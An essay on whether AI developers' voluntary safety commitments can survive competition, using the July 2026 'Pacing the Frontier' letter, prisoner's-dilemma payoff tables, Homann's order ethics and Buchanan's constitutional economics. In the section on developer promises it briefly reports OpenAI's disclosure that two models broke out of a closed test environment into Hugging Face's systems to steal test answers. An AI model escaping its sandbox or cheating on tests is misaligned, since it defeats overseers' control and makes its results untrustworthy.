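# AI safety commitments under competition: industry-wide rules or company virtue

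## Why one company's promise may not survive competition

On 28 July 2026 employees of several rival AI companies published a joint statement on the speed of AI development, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it. Their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, compete to build the most capable AI models, and the signatories wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the work. Business ethics has long dealt with the same problem in other industries. If a company promises to hold back a dangerous product but its rivals make no such promise, or break theirs, the company may lose its place in the market by keeping its word, and someone else may release the product anyway. Economists, philosophers and the companies themselves disagree about whether such promises can last without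 rules that bind every competitor.

The signatories are particularly worried about automated AI research. The leading companies believe that AI systems may soon do much of the work of AI researchers, and progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signatories argued that society may need "the option to buy time" and that nobody has the means to use that option, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing "technical and governance tools". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify that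 a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

The list of signatories is unusual for an industry with such bitter rivalries. It includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together about 4% of the people who list those employers on LinkedIn. He found xAI conspicuously missing. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

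The letter's signatories know the pressure at first hand, and senior people signed at a far higher rate than the rest. But "we cannot slow down alone" is also a convenient belief for a company that would rather not slow down. The letter is therefore good evidence that insiders feel the pressure, but much weaker evidence that nobody could resist it. The US government has shown little interest in binding rules. In September, company heads offered new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. The same month, President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", as Gold reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026).

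### What a developer promises, and what it pays

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53, a 2025 California law, defines one as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad "foundation" model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers raised that threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

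A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to test, safeguard, delay or withhold a model under given conditions. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" risk level, until it can build better controls. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" line, Nolan reports, and OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. So the company that made the promise also judges when it applies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No rule required that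 pause, so it is a small counterexample to the idea that no company ever stops alone.

Safety measures cost money and take time even when no company pauses development. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output about biological weapons. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that on some models these come close to 5% of the total cost of answering users. The company's safety reports on new models often run to hundreds of pages, and Amodei notes that the effort could have gone into commercial advantage. Some competitors run classifiers too, but they are not required to, and he fears "a prisoner's dilemma where companies can defect and lower their costs" by switching them off.

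Customers notice safeguards as well. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Anthropic released models at about the same time and advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer interventions can result from a more accurate filter, with no loss of safety, or from a laxer one, but a customer whose task has just been stopped has little reason to care about the difference.

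A company can lose its largest customers by refusing to allow some uses of its models. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, with mixed results so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company has told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or stay away.

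It is less clear whether competition for staff helps or hurts a company that keeps its safety promise. A reputation for safety attracts some researchers. One, Coxon, joined Anthropic in 2026 for that reason, according to the news site The State of AI, which reported that he thought the safety work there was sincere but difficult to defend once rivals moved. Individual engineers within a company can also come under pressure. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe engineers who raise an ethical concern, are met with indifference and risk losing their jobs to someone more willing to do the work.

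Investors are another source of pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Sales must eventually cover most of that, and they respond quickly to a company's standing in the race. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers a poor result and attributes largely to its models slipping against OpenAI's. A voluntary delay could have the same effect, though restraint did not cause this slip. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Even so, on Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors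 that it will not limit its pace of development unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research. This position is consistent with the letter Amodei had signed three months earlier.

### Two firms, Careful or Rush

A small example makes the mechanism visible. Two firms race to be first with a powerful model. Each chooses Careful or Rush, and neither can control what the other does. Winning is worth 100 points. A disaster costs each firm D points, whichever of them caused it. So for each firm:

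payoff = 100 × (its chance of winning) − D × (the chance of disaster)

The probabilities below are invented, and D is 100, so that a disaster hurts a firm exactly as much as winning helps it.

| Choices | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both Careful | 50% each | 5% | 50 − 5 = 45 each |
| One rushes alone | 80% for the firm that rushes, 20% for the careful one | 20% | 80 − 20 = 60 for the firm that rushes, 20 − 20 = 0 for the careful one |
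| Both Rush | 50% each | 30% | 50 − 30 = 20 each |

If you run one firm and the other is careful, you get 45 by being careful and 60 by rushing, because rushing adds 30 percentage points to your chance of winning and only 15 to the chance of disaster. If the other firm rushes, you get 0 by being careful and 20 by rushing. Rushing still adds 30 percentage points to your chance of winning, but it adds only 10 to the chance of disaster because the situation is already dangerous. Rushing is therefore better for you whatever your rival does, and your rival faces the same choice. Both firms rush and get 20, although both would prefer the 45 they would get if both were careful.

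This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by hurrying whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither hurried. Their chances of winning always add up to 100%, so when both hurry, neither gains an advantage over the other. The chance of disaster, however, is 30% instead of the 5% it would be if neither hurried.

If both firms publicly and sincerely promise to be careful, the numbers in the table stay the same. Each firm is still tempted to break its promise, whether or not it trusts its rival. A firm that believes its rival's promise gets 60 by breaking its own and 45 by keeping it. A firm that doubts its rival's promise gets 20 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it.

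A firm shows unilateral restraint when it keeps its promise to its own disadvantage, though no rule makes its rivals do the same. In the table, the careful firm gives up 20 points and ends with zero, but its restraint lowers the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%. Most of the benefit may go to outsiders, because the payoffs count only the harm to the two firms, and a catastrophe caused by AI would presumably hurt many others. Amodei makes the same point about classifiers when he calls their removal a problem of "negative externalities", meaning harms that fall on outsiders.

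Axios calls the real race "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and many of the letter's signatories talk as if it were one. But the letter's text is also compatible with a milder problem, an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to and defects only if it does not. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge helps a lot in an assurance game, where the obstacle is doubt about the others, but it would not change either firm's choice in the table above. Which game the companies are in depends on the payoffs, above all on D, since a firm that expects to lose enough in a disaster does not want to rush past a careful rival. Strümke and colleagues argue that no company can take on the ethics of AI development alone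 without risking a disadvantage, but they concede that ethical development is sometimes a selling point, which would also change the payoffs.

### Moves and rules

Everything the two firms do in the example is a move, something a competitor does within the game. Rules are constraints that apply to all competitors. Switching off a classifier is a move, and so is keeping it running at a cost of 5%. A law requiring every developer to run one would be a rule. A safety commitment is also a move if it binds only the company that wrote it and that company may rewrite it. This is easy to miss because companies write their commitments like rules, with thresholds and procedures, and call them policies.

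If an authority fines each firm 25 points for rushing, then rushing against a careful rival brings 60 − 25 = 35, less than the 45 from care. Rushing against a rival that also rushes brings 20 − 25 = −5, less than the 0 from care. Care is now the better choice in both cases, so each firm can do what it preferred all along without having to become more virtuous.

A fine works only under two conditions, and both are hard to meet in AI. First, the authority has to catch offenders. If it catches only half of the firms that rush, the expected fine drops to 12.5, rushing past a careful rival is worth 47.5, and firms are again tempted to rush. The signatories asked for technical tools as well as legal ones because a government cannot enforce a slowdown if it cannot tell whether a company has slowed down. Second, the fine has to apply to every competitor. If it applies to only one firm, that firm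 stays careful and gets 0, while its rival rushes and gets 60. The regulated firm does worse than it did with no rule. American companies and officials have this case in mind when they warn that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

The companies might write a rule themselves, and Schulman would like them to start designing one before the government gets involved. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who also signed, warns of antitrust problems, since agreements between rivals to hold back a product are suspect under competition law. Strümke and colleagues instead propose a binding professional code for engineers, modeled on medicine's, so that a company that wanted to rush could find nobody willing to do the work. They expect companies to look for loopholes in any regulation aimed at the companies themselves.

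People draw very different conclusions from the example, even when they accept its arithmetic. Order ethics, a German school of business ethics, holds that morality in a market economy belongs mainly in the rules, because a firm that acts morally on its own puts itself at a disadvantage and may not last. Constitutional economists, who study how people choose the rules they will later live under, add that both firms could agree to the fine before the race begins, since both prefer 45 to 20. Believers in a "race to the top" dispute the table, especially the 80 to 20 split, because they expect a visibly responsible firm to win customers and staff and lead its rivals to follow. Critics of "economism", their name for treating market pressure as an unavoidable force or market success as a moral justification, reject the inference that a firm had to rush because rushing was to its advantage. They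 hold that the people who run the firm chose to rush and have to answer for it.

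## Order ethics: morality belongs in the rules of competition

The fine in the two-firm example got both firms to be careful without making either one kinder. Order ethics builds a theory of business morality on that effect. The theory goes back to Walter Eucken, an economist who founded the Freiburg School in the 1930s with the legal scholars Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth. Eucken feared the power of both cartels and governments. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) explains that he wanted the state to set and enforce the rules of the economy but not direct economic activity itself. A state that intervenes case by case attracts lobbyists and soon becomes unpredictable.

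Eucken also drew the moral conclusion that nobody should demand of people "what the economic order alone can achieve" (quoted in Hedfeld, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Socio-Economic Dilemma*). If clean production costs more and the law allows dirty production, appealing to a factory owner's conscience means asking him to bear a cost that his competitors avoid. Eucken's principles for a competitive economy therefore include liability, so that whoever takes the profit also answers for the damage, and the correction of negative externalities, such as the one Amodei sees in switched-off classifiers.

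### Homann's argument

Karl Homann, a philosopher and economist who held Germany's first chair of business ethics, turned Eucken's remark into a theory. His thesis is that the systematic place of morality in a market economy is the framework of rules, which for him includes the constitution, statutes, property rights, liability and taxes. He set it out in full in *Wettbewerb und Moral* ("Competition and Morality"; Homann, 1990) and repeated it in a 1992 textbook with Franz Blome-Drees. Schramm (2017), another German business ethicist, calls the textbook the "classic" of the approach.

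Homann begins by defending competition on moral grounds. Adam Smith's butcher and baker serve their customers well out of self-interest, and competition in this way improves everyone's chances of living as they choose. Homann accepts no other moral argument for it, and he rejects the popular defense that people exercise their freedom when they buy and sell, because freedom would then depend on how much money they had. If competition is good because it is efficient, repeatedly suspending it for good causes destroys that benefit. Homann accepts that firms will fail and people will lose their jobs, as long as the losers have something to fall back on and the same groups do not lose every time.

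Competition penalizes scrupulous firms as well as lazy ones. Homann quotes Max Weber, who wrote in 1905 that a manufacturer who persistently defies market norms will go under as surely as a worker who cannot adapt to them will end up on the street. Homann takes the idea of *Grenzmoral*, or marginal morality, from the economist Götz Briefs. A firm with low standards saves money, and its rivals have to match it or lose business. Any firm can start this process, so standards sink, usually to the legal minimum, and lower where the authorities seldom catch offenders.

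A decent firm cannot stop this by setting a good example. Moral order in an economy is a public good, so even firms that flout it enjoy its benefits. Homann's example is a firm that buys supplies at low prices on competitive markets and sells its products at high prices through a cartel. No firm can create a moral order alone, and if a few firms cheat, the order breaks down because the others start cheating in self-defense. Scrupulous firms that persist go bankrupt and leave the market to the rest, so on Homann's account their virtue speeds up the erosion of the norm they wanted to uphold.

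The last step is about when a norm is valid. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Homann later extended this principle to competition. If rivals can systematically exploit everyone who follows a norm, he argued, the norm fails in practice and also stops being valid. A valid norm must therefore be incentive-compatible, meaning that the people it binds have reason to follow it, given what they would lose by breaking it. Christoph Lütge, who worked with Homann and now teaches in Munich, has argued that mutually advantageous rules can hold together a modern society whose members share few convictions, though someone still has to write and enforce those rules.

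Order ethicists want rivals to cooperate on some things and compete on others. Homann points out that society deliberately puts sellers into a prisoner's dilemma and sets up a cartel office to stop them from colluding, because customers gain when sellers cannot agree on prices. AI developers are probably in both a desirable dilemma of this kind and a harmful one. The public gains when they undercut each other's prices but may suffer when they cut back on safety tests to keep up with each other. A good rule would set a minimum standard for safety testing and leave developers free to compete on price.

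Homann argues from a model, not from a count of scrupulous firms that failed. He concedes that trust and the tradition of the honorable merchant ease the competitive pressure, but thinks they cannot cancel it in the long run. He also considers two ways out. Large firms that face little competition might spend some of their profits on setting an example, but morality would then depend on competition staying weak. Scrupulous managers might also be better managers, but nothing guarantees it. These answers are good for deciding how to organize an economy, but much less helpful for predicting what a handful of AI developers will do in the next few years, when one company's large reserves or unusual talent could decide the outcome and long-run pressure may take effect too late. Schramm finds the dilemma in many market situations but by no means all, whereas Homann builds his whole method on it.

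### How large the penalty has to be

In the two-firm example with no rule, a firm gains 15 points by rushing if its rival is careful and 20 if its rival also rushes. If a rule penalizes firms every time they rush, the penalty must be more than 20 points for the rule to be incentive-compatible.

| Penalty for rushing | Rushing when the rival is careful (care brings 45) | Rushing when the rival rushes (care brings 0) | What the firm does |
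| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 20 | Rushes in either case |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | Rushes in either case |
| 18 | 42 | 2 | Copies its rival |
| 21 | 39 | −1 | Is careful in either case |

A penalty of 18 is too small. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which two firms that distrust each other will still both rush. A penalty above 20 removes the need for trust, because being careful is then a firm's best choice even if it thinks its rival is completely unscrupulous. Homann wants a rule to create this condition. Neither firm ends up paying the penalty, since both are careful.

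A penalty has to be even larger if it is uncertain. It must exceed 40 points if inspectors catch half of all rushing, and 200 points, twice what the winner of the race gets, if they catch one case in ten. A company that has staked everything on winning may not have 200 points to lose, and raising the fine beyond what it can lose does not deter it any further.

A rule based on Eucken's liability principle could work without anyone watching the firms' daily decisions. Suppose the law made all developers share outsiders' losses, which the example's payoffs leave out, so that each developer lost more than 300 points in a disaster instead of 100. Rushing would still add 30 percentage points to a firm's chance of winning, worth 30 points. But it would also add at least 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of more than 30 points. Neither firm would want to rush, whatever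 it expected of the other. The rule's weakness is that a firm can lose no more than it owns, and the disasters that worry people most could cost far more than any company is worth.

### What the firm still owes

Homann places morality in the rules, but he thinks a firm has duties even in his pure model. He therefore rejects an objection he raises himself, that his theory gives business a certificate of innocence for whatever the rules allow. A firm must not seek an advantage by breaking rules that others keep. It must publicly declare that it wants a moral order and will respect it if others do, a condition Homann takes from Thomas Hobbes. It must also work politically to bring that order about.

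The July 2026 letter comes close to what Homann asks for. Its signatories wanted the means to slow everyone down and did not promise to slow down alone. By his standard this is respectable rather than evasive, but only if the companies that endorsed the letter also push for the rule. A company that endorsed it and then lobbied against every binding proposal would fail in the one duty it can fully carry out despite competition.

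The rules of real markets also have gaps, and Homann expects firms to follow their conscience there until somebody writes the missing rule. Some gaps appear because new technology creates problems that lawmakers have not foreseen. His example in 1990 was genetic engineering, and frontier AI fits just as well. In other cases a rule exists, but the authorities cannot detect or punish violations, or the rule does not apply to competitors from other countries. In each situation, Homann thinks the firm should do what it can short of ruining itself.

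Homann is prepared to excuse a lot when a firm faces foreign competition. In his example, a German firm is bidding to build a plant in Brazil and will lose the contract if it includes equipment to protect the environment, because its price will be too high. Homann says that nobody can demand that the firm include the equipment. It may leave it out, as long as it also presses the government to require it from every bidder. An AI developer could reason in the same way about a costly safeguard that a foreign rival does not use. The comparison is uncomfortable because a later law can require filters on a chimney but may not be able to undo the harm a dangerous model has done. Homann limits the firm's duty by what it costs the firm, and he does not raise that limit in any of these situations when the possible harm is greater.

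Homann does ask firms to take small risks. A firm should make a first moral move when this does not cost too much, then go further if its rivals respond in kind or retaliate at once if they exploit the move. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat, and it can establish an unwritten norm. A developer could try it by sharing a new safety test or by delaying a release for a few weeks. Homann admits that researchers disagree about how much tit for tat can achieve in an industry. It needs many rounds, and a developer that believes the race will soon have a single winner has little reason to expect many more.

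Homann treats separately the case of a manager who has to decide whether to lay off workers he knows will not find other jobs for years, when no change in the law can come in time to help. He calls this the confessor's perspective, in which the manager must answer to his own conscience and a lecture on better rules is no use to him. An engineer who has doubts about a model her company will release on Friday is in the same position. But Homann insists that her question, how she can justify her decision, differs from the question of how a society can bring its economy under moral control. Critics of economism such as Peter Ulrich think he lets companies off too lightly here.

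Homann and Blome-Drees turned these ideas into a grid on which managers place each product or practice according to its profitability and moral acceptance. This version uses examples from the field of AI.

| | High moral acceptance | Low moral acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High profitability | No conflict: a filter that blocks misuse and rarely interrupts legitimate work | Moral conflict: a model that sells well because its developer switched the filter off |
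| Low profitability | Economic conflict: a filter that adds 5% to costs while rivals run none | Nothing to defend: an unsafe model that hardly anyone buys |

A firm with a product in the bottom right corner should give it up. In the two conflict cases, a firm can choose between two strategies. With the competitive strategy, it stays within the existing rules and tries to make the acceptable option profitable, perhaps by building a more accurate filter or finding customers who value safety. With the regulatory strategy, it tries to change the rules so that its rivals bear the same cost. Believers in a race to the top recommend the competitive strategy, and order ethicists do not object to it in principle. But they doubt that it will work often enough, and they want firms to try to change the rules when it does not.

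### Promises that one firm can keep alone

Ingo Pies, a student of Homann's, developed order ethics into an approach he calls ordonomics, which gives companies a larger role in making the rules. In *Moral Commitments and the Societal Role of Business*, Pies, Hielscher and Beckmann (2009) argue that firms can help to find and set rules from which everyone gains, and that they should do so out of prudent self-interest. They treat a moral commitment as a factor of production, which a firm uses to create value much as it uses machines.

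Order ethicists distinguish two kinds of dilemma. In a one-sided dilemma, only one party can exploit the other. Suppose a hospital is considering building its records system on a developer's model. It could not easily leave afterwards, and it fears that the developer would then misuse its patients' data. This fear loses the developer a sale, even if the developer is honest. The developer can solve the problem alone by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for misuse. The contract makes it more attractive to the hospital, and what its rivals do hardly matters.

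In a many-sided dilemma, such as the one between Careful and Rush, each party can exploit all the others. A firm that binds itself alone only becomes easier to exploit, so the firms need a collective commitment that binds them all at once and includes a way to enforce it.

Some safety promises benefit the AI company that makes them, while others put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's long safety reports are mostly of the first kind, because customers, recruits and investors want to know what they are dealing with, and a company that commits to telling them can earn their trust. OpenAI's pledge to pause at the "critical" risk level is a clear case of the second. OpenAI would lose its place in the race by pausing, and rivals that kept going would gain from it. Filters against biological weapons are also mostly of the second kind, since they protect outsiders who pay nothing for the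 protection.

Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance succeeded as an individual commitment, because it showed staff and users that the company would keep its word at great expense. But if the aim is to prevent AI-assisted surveillance, the promise fails as soon as another developer accepts the work, so only a rule for all suppliers would achieve that aim.

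A joint announcement is not necessarily a collective commitment either. Wörsdörfer discusses two from 2023: the White House's principles for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support. He cites both as examples of soft law, which lacks adequate governance and binding force. In the two-firm example, such an agreement would carry a penalty of zero.

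Companies can also help others to bind themselves. Hielscher, Beckmann and Pies (2014) call this a commitment service and list it beside individual and collective self-commitments. A developer would provide such a service if it invented a reliable way to verify a slowdown and gave it to its competitors. It would give up very little, and it would supply the kind of tool that the signatories of the July letter said nobody has.

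### What order ethicists have written about AI

Hedfeld applies ordonomics directly to AI. He agrees with Homann that people who expect corporations to act ethically on their own disregard the pressure of competition. He gives companies a supporting role. They can write ethical principles into their internal procedures and make their systems more transparent, but they cannot remove the cause of the problem. He sorts AI's dilemmas into economic, epistemic, ethical and educational ones. In one, each firm automates to cut its costs, and together the firms eliminate middle-income jobs; the remedy is retraining and social insurance. In another, each developer keeps its model secret to protect its lead, and the public cannot check what the model does; the remedy is audit rights and documentation standards.

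Hedfeld does not include the race to build the most capable model among his dilemmas. He mentions the 2023 open letter that called for a moratorium on large AI experiments, but only to illustrate how public debate helps a society find its rules. His diagnosis applies easily to the race because it is Homann's, but his remedies apply less well. He hopes that audits and documentation will create a "market for responsibility", in which trustworthy firms win business. This is plausible for hiring software, because an employer may pay more for a program that auditors have found to be fair. It is hard to see who would pay a developer for falling behind in the race. The paper is also conceptual, and Hedfeld leaves it to future research to test whether such incentives work in practice.

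Häußermann and Lütge, in *Community-in-the-loop* (2021), treat the ethical problems of AI as conflicts between the values of different stakeholders. They want the members of an economic community to deliberate about the benefits and drawbacks of AI systems and agree on rules for acceptable trade-offs. Because the rules would apply to every firm, following them would not put a firm at a disadvantage, which is also how Homann would solve the problem of competition. But deliberation is most useful where people disagree about what they want, as a bank and its loan applicants may disagree about what makes a credit score fair. The two firms in the example already want the same thing and need a way to hold each other to it.

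Of the three, Wörsdörfer's work is the most relevant to the promises of frontier developers. He writes in Eucken's tradition, which is older than order ethics and focuses more on economic power. He argues that the debate about AI relies too much on corporate self-regulation and voluntary codes, with too little monitoring, enforcement and punishment. He wants binding legislation with stronger oversight, combined with antitrust policy. He also warns of "ethics shopping", in which companies move their work to countries with laxer standards. This is another case of a rule failing to cover a competitor, here because the competitor has moved.

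Wörsdörfer's combination of safety law and antitrust may be harder to achieve in a race than elsewhere. He wants competition policy to reduce the power of large technology companies over consumers and smaller firms. That makes sense if the danger is monopoly, but if the danger is haste, stronger competitors could make it worse. Pies would encourage rivals to bind themselves collectively, but an ordoliberal is likely to suspect a cartel, especially if the rivals agree to delay their products. A state law would avoid that suspicion, but it would still have to overcome the companies' lobbying unless they had their own reasons to accept it. Constitutional economists have tried to say what those reasons might be.

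## Constitutional economics: why rivals might agree to be bound

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, at a time when few professionals wore helmets. His teammate Don Awrey, shaken by the sight, announced that he would start wearing one, whatever anybody said. But Boston television viewers knew that he did not, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) notes in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Players feared that helmets would slow them down and expose them to ridicule. One told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but that the others did it too, and added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them."

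A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that hockey players almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret. A player can consistently vote for the rule and play without a helmet, because on the ice he chooses only for himself and has to take the other players' choices as given, while the vote is on a rule for everyone. The American economist James Buchanan built constitutional economics on this difference between choosing within rules and choosing the rules, and Homann adopted it from him. An AI researcher who signs a letter asking for the means to slow everyone down, then goes back to work on a faster model, is in the same position.

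A rule can also change what people think of those who follow it. Schelling points out that someone who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A developer that delays a model on its own may look to investors as if it has fallen behind. They could not draw that conclusion if every developer had to delay.

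Schelling also asked how many people have to hold back before they benefit from doing so, even though others take advantage of them. He called this number k. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost thinly, however many others use the light for free. Whalers who want to save the whales face a harder problem, because if enough outsiders hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will gain anything. Americans debating whether their companies could slow down without China are partly arguing about k. A partial agreement might be worth having if each careful developer lowers the chance of disaster a little, but the agreement has to cover everybody if one unrestrained developer is enough to cause the disaster.

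### What it costs to agree

Hockey players already have a league that can make rules. AI developers would have to create something like it, or accept a government in that role, and settle how many of them must consent before a decision binds them all. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, explain how a self-interested person would choose. Two costs matter to that person:

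total cost = harm from decisions that others make + cost of reaching agreement

The expected cost of being harmed by other people's decisions falls as more people have to agree, and it is zero under unanimity because nobody consents to being harmed. The cost of reaching agreement rises, slowly at first and then steeply. If a decision needs only a few supporters, the others can replace anyone who asks for too much, but if it needs everyone, any one person can hold out for most of the gains. The best decision rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

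Suppose five developers set up a body that can order all of them to delay a release. The invented figures below give the costs each developer expects, in points.

| Developers who must agree | Harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If any one developer could order a delay, a developer that was behind would order one whenever it needed time to catch up. If all five developers had to agree, the most stubborn could demand an exemption. In this example, the best rule is to require four votes out of five. Suppose also that each developer would lose 40 points by racing on without any such body. The developers would accept a body that needs three or four votes, but they would rather race than join one that needs two votes or all five.

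In their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock say that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement cost almost nothing. In AI it probably costs a lot, because the models change during negotiations. If the cost of reaching agreement doubles, the totals become 62, 46, 40, 46 and 100. The best rule is then a simple majority, which is no better than having no body at all.

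Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could take away their property, and to accept smaller majorities on routine matters. Developers might therefore let a majority decide the format of safety reports. An order to withhold a finished model that cost billions to train is much closer to confiscation, so each developer would want a veto over it. But the power to issue such orders is the one that would matter most in an emergency.

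### Agreeing before anyone knows who is ahead

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing rules cannot tell whether they will be on the winning or the losing side of later decisions, so each of them does best to choose rules that suit an average member. A hockey player who votes for helmets is similarly uncertain, because he does not know who will be hit next. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan developed this idea in 1985 under the name "veil of uncertainty".

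The philosopher John Rawls asked his readers to imagine that they did not know their place in society, whereas Buchanan's veil relies on uncertainty that people actually have. His standard example, according to an article on the economics website Econlib, is the rules of liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but not whether they will cause or suffer the next accident, so they can agree on a fair rule while thinking only of their own interests.

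People find it harder to predict how a rule will affect them when it is general and will last a long time. In Brennan and Buchanan's example, a dairy farmer opposes a cut in the support price of milk because he knows what he would lose. He might still favor a permanent rule against political interference in any price, since he would pay less for other things and cannot easily work out whether he would gain or lose overall.

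To see how much this matters, suppose that one of the two firms choosing between Careful and Rush will turn out to be ahead and will have a 90% chance of winning if both rush. A rule that makes both careful may give the follower time to catch up, or it may preserve part of the lead, so that the leader still wins 70% of the time. As before, the chance of disaster is 30% if both rush and 5% if both are careful.

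| | Both rush | Both careful, lead disappears | Both careful, lead partly survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| Follower | −20 | 45 | 25 |
| A firm that may turn out to be either | 20 | 45 | 45 |

Before anyone knows who will lead, each firm expects 20 points from racing and 45 under either version of the rule, so both should sign. Once one firm is clearly ahead, it loses 15 points by accepting a rule that lets its rival catch up. Agreement should therefore be easiest early in a race.

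The follower could still buy the leader's consent. It gains 65 points from the rule that erases the lead, so it could pay the leader 20 and still be much better off. According to Peter Boettke in the online forum Liberty Matters (2013), Buchanan held that a reform will fail unless reformers offer people who give up a privileged position the present value of the income they expected from it, and credibly commit to paying. An AI company could offer a leading rival a share of its future revenue, but the rival would have to trust it to pay after the lead had gone.

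The July 2026 letter fits the theory fairly well. Anthropic's models slipped against OpenAI's in the same quarter that both companies endorsed it, so neither could be sure of staying ahead. But the companies endorsed only the development of tools for a slowdown, which requires little of them. Once somebody proposes a date or a limit on computing power, each company can calculate what it would lose. Large investments make this easier. Anthropic, which has made huge commitments to spend on computing power, must have a good idea of what a year's delay would cost.

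Two features of the AI race weaken the veil even when nobody knows who will win. Like tit for tat, the veil works best over many rounds, and developers who expect a single lasting winner do not expect many rounds. Developers also disagree about the danger. A firm that expects to lose only 10 points in a disaster, instead of 100, gets 49.5 points if both firms are careful and 47 if both rush. It gains only 2.5 points from the rule and could lose more than that in a few months of negotiation. Buchanan and Tullock thought reasonable discussion could settle disagreements about how rules will work, but researchers have discussed the dangers of AI for years and are still far from agreement.

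### Rules for everyone, written by people with interests of their own

Under a four-out-of-five rule, four developers could order the fifth to delay while they release their own models. Buchanan and Tullock saw a remedy in general legislation. If the body can only pass rules that treat all members alike, being outvoted is less dangerous and people will accept smaller majorities. Suppose this requirement halves the harm from others' decisions in the five-developer example. The totals become 31, 23, 20, 23 and 50. The total is now lowest when three votes out of five are required, and each developer is better off than under any rule in the original table.

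In 1998 Buchanan and Roger Congleton argued that all political decisions should be general in this way. In their view, a majority may decide what it likes as long as the decision applies to the majority too. In the two-firm example, a general rule eliminates the outcomes in which one firm rushes while the other has to be careful, leaving an easy choice between 45 points each and 20 points each. Generality thus supports a safety law that covers every developer and counts against measures that single out one company, such as President Trump's ban on Anthropic's products in federal agencies.

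A generally worded rule can have very uneven effects. A ban on training any model larger than the largest one now in use would apply to everybody, but it would protect whoever owns that model. Conversely, a strict defender of generality would object to revenue thresholds, such as the one in California's SB 53, because they spare smaller companies the heaviest duties. Yet identical duties would be much harder on a start-up than on a giant. Someone has to decide which differences between companies justify different treatment, and the companies will lobby over that decision.

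Buchanan would have expected the lobbying, and he would not have trusted politicians and officials to resist it, because he assumed that they pursue their own interests just as company managers do. A legislator may want donations or a new data center in her district. A regulator may be too strict because the public will blame him for a disaster but not for the useful models he delayed, or too lenient because he hopes to work for one of the companies later. Large developers can also use regulatory capture to shape the rules so that they burden smaller rivals.

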